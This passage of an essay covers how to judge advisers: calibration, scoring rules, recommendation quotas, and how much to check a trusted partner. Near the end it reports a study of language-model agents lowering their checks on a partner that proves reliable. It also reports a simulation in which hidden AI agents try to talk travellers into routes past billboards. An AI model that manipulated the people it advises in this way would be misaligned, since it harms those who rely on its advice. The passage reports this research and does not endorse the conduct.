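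One method of this kind uses the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a separate record for each. If one of them has been exactly right so far, or the forecaster has never used it, he uses it now. Otherwise he looks for two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. Perhaps floods have followed 45% of his forecasts of 40%, and 44% of his forecasts of 50%. Such a pair must exist, because a forecast of 0% can only be too low and one of 100% can only be too high. He then picks one of the two at random. A flood would worsen the lower forecast's record and improve the higher one's, and a dry spring would do the opposite. With the right odds for the random pick, the expected worsening and improvement nearly cancel, whether or not there is a flood. In the long run, his forecasts stay calibrated to within about one step of the scale.

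A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a flood year from a dry one. Suppose floods come half the time. One engineer always says 50%. Another says either 90% or 10%, and floods follow 90% of her 90% forecasts and 10% of her 10% forecasts. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the farmer set her sluice. The farmer can measure the difference by averaging the squared gap between each engineer's forecasts and the outcomes, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. The first engineer scores 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. She should compare engineers on the same springs, because anyone can score well where it never floods.

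She can do this without knowing any hydraulics. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens when he predicted. The farmer can therefore ask the engineer to restate his claims as predictions she can check by looking, such as how high the water will reach on a post, and to write them down beforehand.

Some outcomes take expertise to recognise. To learn whether the loop has contaminated her well, she can send samples to a laboratory that doesn't know who dug the channel or what he predicted. She then has to trust the laboratory, but it has no reason to favour either answer.

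All of these scores measure skill. A forecasting record helps her judge his goals only on questions where those goals would change his answers.

### A quota on recommendations

A record can also limit an adviser in advance. If everyone knows how often a recommendation should be right over many cases, the decision-maker can let the adviser make it only that often. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general result of this kind for groups whose members each privately know what they want.

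*Linking Decisions and Storable Votes* (Costa, 2010) explains the idea with voting. If people vote on one question, anyone can claim to feel strongly about it. If they vote on two and each may claim strong feelings about only one, they have to reveal which matters more to them. With many questions, each person gets a budget of strong and weak claims that matches how often people really have such feelings. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that people then do best to be as truthful as the budget allows, and that the loss from private information becomes negligible as the number of linked decisions grows. *Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2021) notes that such budgets are useful when the parties can't use payments to align their interests.

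Suppose a mechanic will see a hundred cars, each with an even chance of needing a new engine. He earns more from replacing an engine than from a tune-up, so without a quota he would replace all hundred. The taxi company that owns the cars tells him to recommend exactly fifty new engines and fifty tune-ups. He can no longer gain by replacing more engines, so he only decides which cars get them.

The number of cars that really need an engine will differ from fifty by about four on average, so even a mechanic who follows the quota as honestly as he can will get about four cars wrong. With four cars and a quota of two, he would get 19% wrong on average. With 10,000 cars the figure would be 0.4%, which is why the method needs many cases.

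However, Jackson and Sonnenschein's voters report their own wishes, so they care which of their claims are true. The mechanic reports what somebody else's car needs, so how he uses his fifty engines depends on what else he wants. The table uses the earlier payoffs of 10 for the right repair and −20 for the wrong one.

| Mechanic's motive, apart from wanting to sell engines | Which cars get the fifty engines | Wrong repairs in 100 | Company's average per car |
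|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers to do the right repair | Those that need them | 4 | 8.8 |
| Would rather not examine the cars | Fifty at random | 50 | −5 |
| Earns extra by removing sound engines and reselling them | Those that don't need them | 96 | −18.8 |

The quota neutralises the incentive to sell as many engines as possible. It should also make an honest mechanic less afraid that replacing a needed engine will damage his reputation, because every mechanic will have replaced fifty by the end. It does nothing about laziness, or about a mechanic who profits from choosing the wrong cars. That mechanic still meets the quota exactly, so the company's engine total is the same as if he were honest.

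The engineer's share in the mill is a motive of this last kind. If half the farms in the district need loops, the farmers could agree to let him recommend fifty loops per hundred farms. He would then recommend them for the farms nearest the millpond, whether or not those farms flooded. Setting a quota also requires knowing how often a recommendation should be needed. The farmers may know how often fields flood, but nobody knows how often to expect a plan better than any they could think of.

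### When to stop checking

Checking takes effort, so people who have dealt with each other for a long time tend to do less of it. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies whether this is wise in a simulated population whose members play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and tend to copy more successful strategies. Each player earns 1 per round when both cooperate, and checking what the other player did lowers a player's payoff.

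One strategy begins as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Once the other player has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the strategy always cooperates and checks only a random quarter of the rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat. A rival strategy exploits this by cooperating until the first strategy stops checking every round, then always defecting.

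With about fifty rounds per pair, the trusting strategy was the most common as long as each check reduced a player's payoff by no more than about 0.3. Tit-for-tat did well when checks carried no deduction but quickly became less common as the deduction grew. When the deduction was very large, most of the population always defected. The random checks limit how much an exploiter can gain. He can betray his partner for about four rounds before a check catches him, which earns him about 8 in total, while cooperating for the remaining 47 rounds would have earned him 47.

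Trusting players did best when they checked at a moderate rate. Those who checked too often wasted effort, and exploiters took advantage of those who checked too rarely. When checking took little effort, careless trust reduced cooperation across the population. Exploiters also took over when the stakes were very high and each pair played only about twenty rounds. Han and colleagues assume that a check always reveals what the other player did. The farmer's checks are much weaker, so a few random checks would protect her less.

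Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how much language models reduce their checking when a partner proves reliable. Four agents had to escape from a room by combining the answers to four puzzles into a password. Three were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a scripted partner whose reliability Chen controlled. An agent could pay a coin to check a puzzle that another agent had answered. An agent that offered a wrong password died, and if no agent offered a password, the game eliminated one at random. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

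When the partner was always right, four of the six models checked about 60% to 85% less than the same models without memory. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 1.3 checks per game with memory, compared with 4.9 without it. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking only a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at the partner who had failed, while the two larger Claude models checked the whole team again.

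The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the same two failures came far apart. By the farmer's arithmetic, two failures cut the odds to a quarter whenever they happen. But it assumes the partner never changes, and two failures in a row might reasonably suggest that something has gone wrong with him. Chen thinks the models represent the record as a compressed story, in which only adjacent failures form a pattern.

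The model that never came to trust its partner had the worst result in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. That result depends on the rules, which made hesitation deadly. The partner's failures also followed a fixed script and served no purpose, so the experiment shows how these models respond to an unreliable partner, but not how they would fare against one that behaves well in order to be trusted. Chen ran each pattern of failures only ten times per model.

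In Sinha, Das and colleagues' *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), some of the advisers did have other goals. In a simplified New York, 150 agents tried to reach their destinations, while 100 others, whose identities were hidden, tried to talk them into taking routes past billboards. All the agents began as copies of one small language model, and the experimenters retrained both groups over ten rounds on what had happened in the simulations. The travellers therefore learned general lessons about which advice to follow, but did not build up a record of each adviser.

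The share of travellers who reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the last round, and travellers became more willing to follow good advice from one another. But even in the eighth round, the safest, 70.7% of them passed a billboard at some point. Throughout the experiment, they refused more than 90% of the suggestions to go straight to one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the remaining harm was mostly delayed or indirect, so a traveller who scored each piece of advice by its next step would have missed most of that harm.
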